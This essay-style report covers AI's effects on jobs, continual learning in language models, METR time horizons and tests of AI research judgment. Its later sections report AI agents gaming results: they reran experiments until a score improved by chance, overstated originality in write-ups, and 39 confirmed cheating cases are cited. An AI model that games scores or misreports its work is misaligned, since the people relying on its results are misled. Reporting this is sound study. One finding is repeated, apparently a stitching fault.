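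Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that a firm considering an AI agent needs to know how predictable its failures are, as well as how often it succeeds. If an agent gets the same 70% of tasks right every time, the firm can safely give it those tasks, but if it could fail at any task, a person has to check everything. His team measured this kind of reliability in models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose steeply, while reliability rose by only five to ten percentage points. Where one failed step can ruin the whole product, as in the O-ring model, that gap would keep people in many jobs whose individual steps AI can usually do.

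He also divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering something the engineer understands well enough to take responsibility for. Writing code was perhaps a third of the work, so even an agent that did it instantly would leave the other two-thirds. He thinks those parts are growing as code becomes easier to produce.

Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI will soon build better AI, but denies that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work. Most of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. Firms have to connect AI to their existing systems, professionals' unwritten knowledge has to reach the models, and legislatures have to change rules that forbid some uses. Even if a computer designs a new medicine quickly, clinical trials can take 10 to 15 years. *Take the messy job* (Owens, 2026) gives an example from Garicano's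 research with Paul Heaton on American police departments. Departments that only installed crime-mapping computers saw no improvement in crime, while those that benefited had also changed how they deployed officers and made commanders answer for results.

This is mainly an argument about speed. Narayanan expects AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades, and says that society will "definitely get there". His other argument, that people working with AI may stay ahead of AI working alone, could apply for longer. But he describes this as a race that people can win with effort and good policy, and he grants that winning may become impossible in some distant future.

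*Messy Jobs* (2026), by Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, focuses on how tightly a job's tasks are tied together. It calls a job clean if it consists of one task that is easy to check, and messy if removing one task would stop the others from being done properly. Long-distance truck driving is fairly clean, because somebody else loads the truck and plans the route. A bank manager who looks after small businesses has a messy job, because what they learn from researching a client's finances shapes their conversation with that client. Difficulty does little to protect a job from automation, as computers mastered chess early even though it is extremely hard for people.

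Garicano's essay *The task is not the job* gives three reasons why separating a job's tasks can be expensive. A firm may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need. Doing one task may help with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after talking to the patient. And when several contributors produce one result, the firm may struggle to tell who is responsible for a mistake. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm that had used a specialised model for two years said that separating delicate calls from routine ones would mean too much switching between AI and people.

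The essay also contrasts accountants with bookkeeping clerks. A well-known 2013 study put the chance that accountants' work could be automated at 94%. The United States now has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and government statisticians expect that number to grow by 5% by 2034, while the number of bookkeeping clerks falls by 6%. Employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its peak around 2000, because customers could easily do the booking themselves, but average pay at travel agencies rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average by 2025. The remaining agents sell planning and access to luxury travel.

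These examples show that a tightly connected job can survive when AI does part of it, but not what happens when AI can do all of it. If switching between AI and people is expensive, a firm has a good reason to keep the whole job with a person while the person is better at the delicate parts, and to give it all to the AI once the AI is better at those too. Garicano also argues that organisations need somebody with the authority to settle disputes. This argument does not depend on skill in the same way, but he accepts that AI could in principle acquire that authority if societies built the institutions for it.

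### Keeping the job on worse terms

David Oks, an essayist, made a similar case to a wider audience in 2026. He argued that the question for employers is whether people and AI together produce more than AI alone, that human bottlenecks slow automation everywhere, and that people want far more software, legal services and entertainment than they now buy. He concluded that ordinary people don't have to worry.

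A critic on the web forum LessWrong accepted much of his economics but rejected this conclusion. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues that people can keep their jobs while their pay falls, beginners find no way in, and the owners of AI take most of the gains. Demand for a product can also rise while demand for the people who make it falls. If one person with an AI model can make an advertisement that used to need a director, a camera operator and an editor, far fewer workers may produce many more advertisements. The critic thinks bottlenecks will protect workers well until about 2029 and considerably less from 2030 to 2034, partly because new firms built around AI will not share the old firms' inefficiencies.

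*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, by the *Messy Jobs* economists Garicano, Li and Wu, describes how pay can fall while jobs survive. In their account, the effect of AI on an occupation depends on the cost of splitting its tasks apart. Owens reports that productivity rises most when firms split them, but that the workers who did the automated task then compete for the remaining work, which lowers the pay for it. The focus that Gans and Goldfarb describe has the opposite effect, because it makes each hour of the remaining work more valuable. Which is stronger depends largely on demand.

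*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) presents a model in which total labour income can collapse without any fall in the average income of the jobs that people still fill. If a hundred people earn $60,000 each and ninety-eight lose their jobs, the average among those still working is unchanged, but the group's total earnings fall by 98%. Surveys of pay among travel agents or radiologists cannot detect this loss unless they also count the people who left or never entered the occupation.

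### Who is being hired

The best recent evidence on entry routes comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows the same American firms, all users of the payroll company ADP, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. Together the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The paper ranks occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, divides them into five groups, and compares employment by age since November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared.

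They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6%, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%. Among workers aged 22–25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. In data to July 2025, this gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

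Firms produced this gap mainly by hiring fewer young people, since departures fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Employment fell most in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from books than knowledge gained through practice. AI has barely affected base pay so far. These findings therefore support the LessWrong critic's worry about entry routes much more than the worry about wages.

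It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Among firms present since 2018, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, the difference halved to 9 points. Adjusting for interest rates and remote work as well reduced it to 8 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Education might explain part of the gap instead of AI, but if AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting for education might remove some of AI's own effect. Some of the trends also began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. But the gap has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

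If firms are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, the effect will show up only slowly in total employment, since workers aged 22–25 are less than a tenth of the sample and experienced people can keep their jobs for decades. Hiring fewer beginners now could also leave fewer people able to check AI's work later.

### What employment can tell us about permanence

Present employment is good evidence that jobs don't vanish as soon as AI can do their main task, but poor evidence that people will keep those jobs permanently. Optimists and pessimists expect much the same thing at this stage. The O-ring model, Restrepo's sudden route and the messy-jobs argument all allow pay and employment to rise while AI does most of a job, and their predictions differ only once AI can do the rest. English transport used more horses than ever in the age of the railway, even though horses were later replaced.

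A better test would be an occupation in which AI already matches people at nearly every step, and translation comes closest. Narayanan says that AI was almost as good as human translators nearly a decade ago, but that their employment has stayed roughly stable, partly because there is always more to translate. The LessWrong critic lists translators among the people AI is already displacing. Both could be right if translators still have work but earn less per page, or if experienced translators have kept their clients while newcomers find none. The number of working translators would not reflect the first change and might be slow to reflect the second.

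## Keeping work going over weeks and months: memory and learning on the job

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggested that AI replaces knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained through practice. The owner of the coffee-parts firm learned most of what she knows about her suppliers and customers through practice. An AI agent may know far more than she does about gaskets in general, but it has trouble learning from practice and remembering what it learned.

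### Why a language model starts afresh

A language model stores what it learns in training as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model produces useful output. The developer then freezes them until the next version comes out. The Transformer article *Teaching AI to learn* notes that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights. For now this is a useful safeguard, because malicious users could otherwise teach a model to be racist.

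Within a session, the model also works from the text in its context window, which holds the instructions, any documents and the conversation so far. Some models can take in two million tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 25 novels. This text is lost when the session ends, and the next session starts with the same weights and an empty window. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. A chatbot that seems to remember its user draws on a separate database of earlier chats.

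Continual learning means learning lasting lessons from experience after training, without losing earlier skills. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which introduces a test of this ability, writes one step of learning as

(θₙ₊₁, sₙ₊₁) = U(θₙ, sₙ, eₙ)

where θ stands for the weights, s for anything the system stores outside them, e for the new experience, and U for the method of learning from it. As long as the weights are fixed, everything an agent learns at work has to go into s.

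### Three ways around the problem

The simplest approach is to keep the whole history of the work in the context window. When the window fills up, software replaces the older text with a summary, which keeps whatever seemed important at the time. A summary of the coffee-parts firm's spring emails might record that the firm changed its gasket supplier over poor quality, but leave out the batch number that the owner needs when a customer complains in the autumn.

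An agent can also write notes to a file or database. Search software later finds the notes that look relevant and adds them to the context window, a method called retrieval. Notes survive from one session to the next, and people can read and correct them. But the agent may fail to record something it later needs, and the search may miss the note that matters. *Transformer* likens the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on clues tattooed on his body.

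Notes can also make a model perform worse. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, gave a coding model a stream of repair tasks from several recurring families and let it save instructions that had passed a test. An instruction that helped with one family could hurt performance on another. The model's average score was 0.008 lower with a single shared store of instructions than with no saved instructions. When the instructions were sorted by family, the score was 0.055 higher than with none.

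The third approach is to update the weights, so that the model can use what it has learned without looking it up. But the same weights hold everything the model knows, so changing them to add a new skill can ruin old ones. Researchers noticed this in small neural networks in 1989 and named it catastrophic forgetting. It also happens in large modern models. Developers can limit the damage by mixing old training material with the new, but that is slow and expensive.

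A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones. These take up about as much memory as a short phone video, so even a small firm could have its own. According to Transformer, they can adjust what a model already knows but can't teach it an unrelated subject. They also work only with the model they were made for, so a firm that moves to a newer model has to train a new set, though it can keep its notes.

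Google's "sleep" framework is a more ambitious attempt to update the weights. Behrouz and colleagues start from a model in which some layers change often and others rarely. The model takes in new material while "awake" and receives little or no input during "sleep". In the first stage of sleep, the system activates unused weights in the slower layers and trains them to reproduce what the faster layers have learned, which leaves the older weights intact. In the second stage, "dreaming", the model generates its own practice material and trains on it. The researchers report that sleep helped in tests of absorbing new facts, learning from a few examples, understanding long texts and continual learning.

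Google Research's *The sleep framework* presented this work to a wider audience in October 2026, although a version of the paper had been public since September 2025. The work builds on an earlier Google design, Nested Learning, which the team had tried on models of up to 1.3 billion weights, whereas Transformer cites an estimate of about a trillion for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". He said a machine that learned as people do would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was trying to solve. Behrouz also said he doubted that his results were enough for continual learning.

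### The dispute over how much this matters

In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called AI models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He argued that it would keep AI from replacing most office workers and that nobody would solve it within the next few years. An employee becomes valuable by absorbing the details of a job and learning from mistakes, while a model is no better at the job after six months than on its first day. Patel compared relying on written instructions to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away at the first wrong note and giving the next pupil a description of what went wrong. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed that the problem was important.

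Two people at Anthropic were more optimistic. Dario Amodei said in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

Others thought the argument was irrelevant. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expected that scaling up existing systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made the weaker claim that models could transform the economy even if they never learned on the job.

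### Tests of learning on the job

An agent can do well on a series of tasks because it learns as it goes, or because it was good at them from the start. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separated the two by running each system with its memory and then again with a fresh start for every task. They measured

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

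A system that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has gained 15 of a possible 60 points, or 25%.

The benchmark has six kinds of work, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews, and scores higher if it uses fewer queries. The column names are cryptic, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. An agent that works this out early can answer later questions quickly. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

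The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history in its context window, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. GPT-5.4 gained about 20% with either the full history or a commercial memory product, but only 7.8% with a notepad. The most expensive memory system cost $62.80 a run, about twice as much as the best system, and gained 8.6%. Systems often failed to correct early mistakes or drew general rules from coincidences. Results also varied a lot by task. The best system improved at sales forecasting by its third attempt, but learned almost nothing from a series of disease studies.

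The plain history may not work as well in a real job. The benchmark's sequences contain tens of tasks, while several years of a firm's records and correspondence could overflow any current context window. Asawa and colleagues also tested only methods that leave the model's weights fixed.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks. Each task has five assignments from the same job, with later assignments building on earlier ones, and an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next. Even with feedback and a second try, the best system, Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 5, passed only 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of the tasks.

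These figures don't clearly show that agents learn poorly, because ordinary mistakes could produce much the same result as bad memory. An agent that never learned anything, but had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached, would pass about 46% of the assignments and complete about 24% of the tasks. Testing the same agent without its memory and comparing the results, as *Continual Learning Bench* does, would show how much it had learned.

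In *AgentCL*, Yiheng Shu and colleagues try to control the experience that agents learn from by building streams of tasks in coding, research and reasoning. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), *AgentCL* tests memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

Running a business tests whether an agent can stay on course when nobody gives it the next task. In 2025 the start-up Andon Labs had several models run a simulated vending machine. The better ones usually made a profit, but every model had some runs in which it misread a delivery date, forgot an order or got sidetracked, and rarely recovered. These failures had no clear link to when the context window filled up, which suggests that lack of memory was not the main cause.

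The same year, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, and the shop lost money. An employee questioned offering a staff discount when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed to drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the losses are weak evidence of how a current model would do. The discount episode is still a good example of something a business owner provides, which is sticking to a decision from one month to the next.

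### Who has been right so far

With less than a month of 2026 left, Douglas's prediction looks wrong. Google Research still described language models as largely static once deployed when it introduced the sleep framework in late October. The prediction might be defensible if "satisfying" included good notes and long context windows, but even the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Newer models may do better than those tested, though probably not by enough to call the problem solved.

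Patel has therefore been right that the problem would be hard to solve, at least for the first year and a half. It is less certain that this problem is what keeps office workers in their jobs. Payroll data show no widespread job losses, which fits his argument, but slow adoption and unreliable agents would also explain that. Amodei gave no date or test, so the evidence can't show that he was wrong. Mowshowitz's claim has held up well, since models with fixed weights already do much of the work of programming.

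Companies may keep the weights of some models fixed long after they know how to update them safely in a laboratory. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has pointed out that if a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests its developer ran beforehand may no longer apply. Liu adds that systems with several parts learning at once can become hard to control, because it is difficult to tell which part caused a mistake. Where models stay fixed, people would continue to provide the continuity they lack.

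### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known evidence that AI can keep going on long work comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

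METR first works out how long each task takes a person. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. About four people typically attempt each task, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For 29% of the 228 tasks, METR had no valid measurement and used an expert's estimate instead.

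METR then runs the AI agent on each task several times and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, and t is the time the task takes a person. METR estimates α and β separately for each AI system. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its chance of success falls faster as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance of success the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β). If β were 0.7, the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, so an agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about two hours.

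The horizon has grown very quickly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, re-estimated the pace using more tasks. The latest figure comes from METR's November update, as reported in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

| Period or report | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 2019–2025, as first reported in 2025 | about 7 months |
| Since 2023, as reported in January 2026 | 131 days (4.3 months) |
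| Since 2024, as reported in January 2026 | 89 days (2.9 months) |
| November 2026 report | about 3.6 months |

Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about 10. METR's estimate for the period since 2024 was already under seven months, so the November figure does not mean that progress had just sped up. The tasks also changed between the reports, so the rates are not strictly comparable. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week but still do worse than people on tasks that call for judgment.

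### Why the longest estimates are weak

The trend is better established than the latest time-horizon estimates. METR's January 2026 task set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. In March, Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Models had solved so many of the tasks that the rest were of little use for comparing them. METR warned in May that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had.

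The November update added much longer tasks, but most of the times given for how long humans take to complete them are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". It is hard to find four people for each task who will spend several weeks on a test exercise.

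ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a consistent error in these times as large as the usual difference between people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are and might affect the trend itself.

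Equal increases in the horizon also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Horizons on real work appear to be far shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, the 80% horizon was about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam calculated that estimates based on METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He extrapolated those estimates from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but this can't explain all of such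 a large gap.

### A long task is not a long memory

METR measures time horizons with self-contained tasks that have clear instructions and a definite measure of success. A two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge could do in two hours. An experienced employee who already knew the project might need much less time. The time horizon therefore leaves out most of what the coffee-parts owner has learned since she opened the firm, and an agent with a one-week horizon may not be able to work there for a week as an employee would.

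A thousand one-hour problems also don't add up to a thousand-hour task in METR's sense, because a thousand people could each solve one. Yet much of the owner's work is small jobs like these. Answering a customer takes her ten minutes, and she does it well because she remembers that customer's last three complaints.

Still, time horizons have some bearing on continuity. METR's typical long task is fixing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault, and an agent can't do that without keeping track of what it has already tried. As horizons grow, an agent can also take over larger pieces of work, so people need to carry information between pieces less often. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow from a working week to a working year, which is about 50 times as long, in about 20 months. An agent that could complete a year-long project from a written brief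 would remove many of the handovers where people now supply continuity, though somebody would still have to know enough to write the brief.

### What would be left if machine memory worked

If an agent at the coffee-parts firm could remember everything that happened there and learn from it as well as the owner does, she would lose most of her role in keeping work going over weeks and months, because most of that role depends on her remembering and learning better than the agent. The agent would not need a perfect memory to replace her in that role. People forget things too, and when they leave, the firm loses whatever they knew but never wrote down.

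Keeping promises would depend on the owner less than one might expect. A machine with a decent memory could remember the café chain's discount in January and take it off the invoice. Who is bound by the promise is a legal matter. If she runs the firm as a company and put the discount in a contract, the company owes it, and would still owe it after she sold the business and everyone who remembered the conversation had left.

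Personal relationships are partly status-based, because it can matter who the other person is. If the café chain's buyer likes dealing with the owner because she knows his machines, an agent that knew them equally well might satisfy him. But if, after eight years, he wants to deal with her in particular, no improvement in memory will make the agent a substitute. Her role then lasts as long as he will pay for it, perhaps through a slightly higher price. Some people evidently don't need the other party to be human, or even to be able to learn. Transformer remarks that today's models have already "convinced millions of people to fall in love with them".

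A lasting legal identity depends entirely on status, not ability. The landlord and the café chain need a party that will still exist next year and that they can hold to a contract. Under present law an agent cannot be that party, however good its memory, but a company can, and it keeps its identity even when all its staff change. The law therefore requires somebody to be responsible for the agents, but doesn't require that person to remember anything. One owner could be responsible for a great many agents, so this part of the role could last indefinitely and still provide very few people with a living.

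## Deciding what to work on: goals, plans and judgment

Even if an agent could finish a year-long project from a written brief, somebody would still have to decide what the brief should ask for. At the coffee-parts firm, that decision has three parts, and people are much more likely to keep some than others.

Planning means working out how to reach a goal that somebody has already set. Once the owner has decided to sell 200 reconditioned grinders by June, she has to work out how many broken ones to buy, when to order parts and when to start advertising. Judgment means telling which work is promising when feedback is slow or unclear. The owner chose grinders over espresso machines partly on a hunch about what small cafés would want in two years. Even if the grinders sell badly, she may never find out whether espresso machines would have sold better. Goal-setting means deciding what the work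 is for. She might want as much money as possible, or she might accept less to keep both packers on and take Fridays off, and sales figures don't show which she should choose.

### Centaurs in chess

Chess players tried separating strategy from calculation long before office workers did. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year Kasparov promoted Advanced Chess, a new form of the game in which each player could consult a chess program, or engine. The engine would calculate and the person would supply the strategy. He tried it in León, Spain, against Veselin Topalov, whom he had beaten 4–0 a month earlier in rapid games without computers. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov's great advantage had been in calculation, which the engines now did for both players.

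In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with chess engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, having worked out which engine to trust in which kind of position. Teams of people and machines became known as centaurs, after the half-human, half-horse creatures of Greek myth.

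Kasparov concluded in *The New York Review of Books* in 2010 that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working could beat a strong computer, or even a strong player with a machine and a worse way of working. Economists applied the idea to jobs. Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee used freestyle chess in *Race Against the Machine* (2011) to argue that people should compete alongside machines, and Tyler Cowen made it a model for well-paid work in *Average Is Over* (2013).

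Centaurs lost their advantage over chess engines gradually. Teams with people in them were still doing well in freestyle events in 2014, but engines got stronger every year, and a person who overruled one was more and more likely to be wrong. In December 2017 Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing tens of millions of games against itself. It played 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest engines of the time, winning 28 and losing none. Grandmasters admired how it gave up pieces for advantages that appeared dozens of moves later, the kind of strategy that people were supposed to bring to a centaur. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all the games in recent world championship finals have been draws, so the person rarely changes the result.

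Human strategy therefore stayed useful for about fifteen to twenty years after a machine had beaten the best player, which is long enough for a career but far from permanent. The precedent applies best to planning, because chess has a fixed goal and every finished game has a definite result. AlphaZero could test its strategy in millions of games, while the owner of the coffee-parts firm can try a new product perhaps once a year. Chess offers no precedent for handing over goal-setting, because engines took over only the job of finding the best moves. People still decide whether to play, and they mostly play each other.

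### Why checkable skills improve faster

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to write code and solve mathematical problems. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely. To score code, the program can run it against a set of tests. This takes seconds and costs almost nothing, so the model can learn from an enormous number of attempts.

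Judgment is harder to train this way, partly because results can take a long time to arrive. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could invent ways of training other models to behave better. Each method took about 30 minutes of training to try, and five agents working in parallel could score roughly 150 methods within 48 hours. If each trial had taken a week, the same work would have taken them about 30 weeks. The owner will need two years to test her hunch about cafés, and she will get only one result.

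The other difficulty is noise. Suppose a judge tells a good proposal from a bad one correctly with probability q. If each decision has only a small effect on the outcome, the number of attempts needed to learn from this judge is roughly proportional to

1 / (2q − 1)²

Training with a judge who is right 90% of the time takes about 1.6 times as many attempts as training with a perfect judge. If the judge is right 60% of the time, it takes 25 times as many. At 50% the judge is guessing at random, and no number of attempts will help. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge consistently prefers confident writing, for example, training will teach the model to write confidently.

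Measured progress fits this explanation. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify. They did much worse when they had to use strategic judgment or anticipate what an adversary would do.

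### When the answer comes back within hours

People have tested machine judgment most thoroughly in AI research, because AI companies hope to automate that research. The results vary widely depending on how soon the model gets feedback on whether it was right.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. It set eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or making a model resist malicious prompts. The model or human expert under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so programming skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model had a "compute multiplier" of 2.

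The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it was more efficient than the best of at least two experts on each task. It also cost about a thirtieth as much. The multiplier of leading models had doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, ignoring how much computing they used, doubled only about every 14.6 months throughout, so the recent acceleration has been more in how fast models reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

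Chen and colleagues asked more directly whether agents need a person to tell them which direction to take. Their agents tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods, and contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and picking the best of 150 noisy scores overstates the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest.

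They also compared 30 new runs that started from an experienced person's idea with another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the human ideas gave no detectable benefit. But people had still decided which kinds of misbehaviour mattered and how to score them, and the agents could hardly have begun without those scores.

People have therefore lost all or nearly all of their lead in choosing what to try next when a reliable score comes back within hours. That lead was based on capability, and it disappeared much as the centaur's did.

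### When nobody can tell for months

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents work with no score to improve. An agent had six days and $3,000 worth of model use, plus computing for experiments, to answer the central question of each of two research papers that had not yet come out. The researchers who wrote those papers then graded the results as they would submissions to a leading conference. One result received 2 out of 6 and the other received 1, both clear rejections.

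The agents did all the engineering themselves and proposed directions close to the ones the authors had taken. But they dismissed promising hypotheses after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half their budget for model use. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and found many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the study. So they had some trouble recognising weak work, but at least as much trouble knowing what to do about it.

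Two papers is a very small sample, and the graders knew a machine had done the work and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and his co-author Narayanan had also already argued that AI will spread slowly. But a repeat on one of the papers, with a different company's model and software, produced nearly all the same failures.

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 to devise a new training technique, with 3,000 hours of chip time each. They compared the results with a technique that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for the extra time it took and excluded improvements that broke the rules. Fable 5's technique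 made no real improvement.

Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both write-ups overstated how original and useful the work was. Chen and colleagues found that their agents also reran experiments this way, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases of cheating they confirmed among 1,601 attempts.

Poor judgment does not fully explain this failure. Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training did better but still could not fully match its results, even though they no longer had to come up with the idea. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out both remain obstacles. The evidence also covers only one invention, and a researcher who had never read the paper might not have come up with it either.

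Choosing among proposals takes less work than carrying out a whole project, but models are not clearly good at that either. *rTaste* (2026) found that agents were better at proposing cheap experiments than at choosing between them. Their forecasts of the results were more accurate than a simple base rate, but the experiment an agent picked from its own five proposals was not measurably better than the first one it wrote down.

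Baig and colleagues (2026) built another test of research judgment, *TASTE*. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that it scores models against experts' preferences, not against how the research turned out, so a model that disagreed with the experts might be right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would be. It compared more than 90,000 proposals, which six models wrote using the literature up to 2025, with the papers that human researchers published in 2026. The models took up the same problems and methods as people but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Experts who did not know which work was human rated the models' proposals lower, with the largest gap in how likely they were to succeed. They gave the worst ratings to proposals that no human paper resembled, so the models' more original proposals seem to have been weaker. But these ratings are also experts' opinions,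 and nobody has run all the experiments.

*rTaste* (2026) found that agents were better at proposing cheap experiments than at choosing among them. They predicted the results more accurately than a simple base rate did, but the experiment an agent picked from its own five proposals was not detectably better than the first one it wrote.

METR's November update covered the long tasks behind its latest time horizon, as well as work that calls for judgment. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new tests of AI and had METR's researchers score them. The researchers found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff are not neutral judges of what makes a good test, but their opinion carries some weight because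 they would have used the tests.

Ordinary office work requires judgment along with other skills. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities. A high average across many benchmarks evidently doesn't guarantee that a model can do this work well enough.

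### How much human judgment slows research down

If people's judgment were the main obstacle to faster AI research, better AI would speed up research only a little. The best evidence on this comes from inside Anthropic, and most of it is secret.

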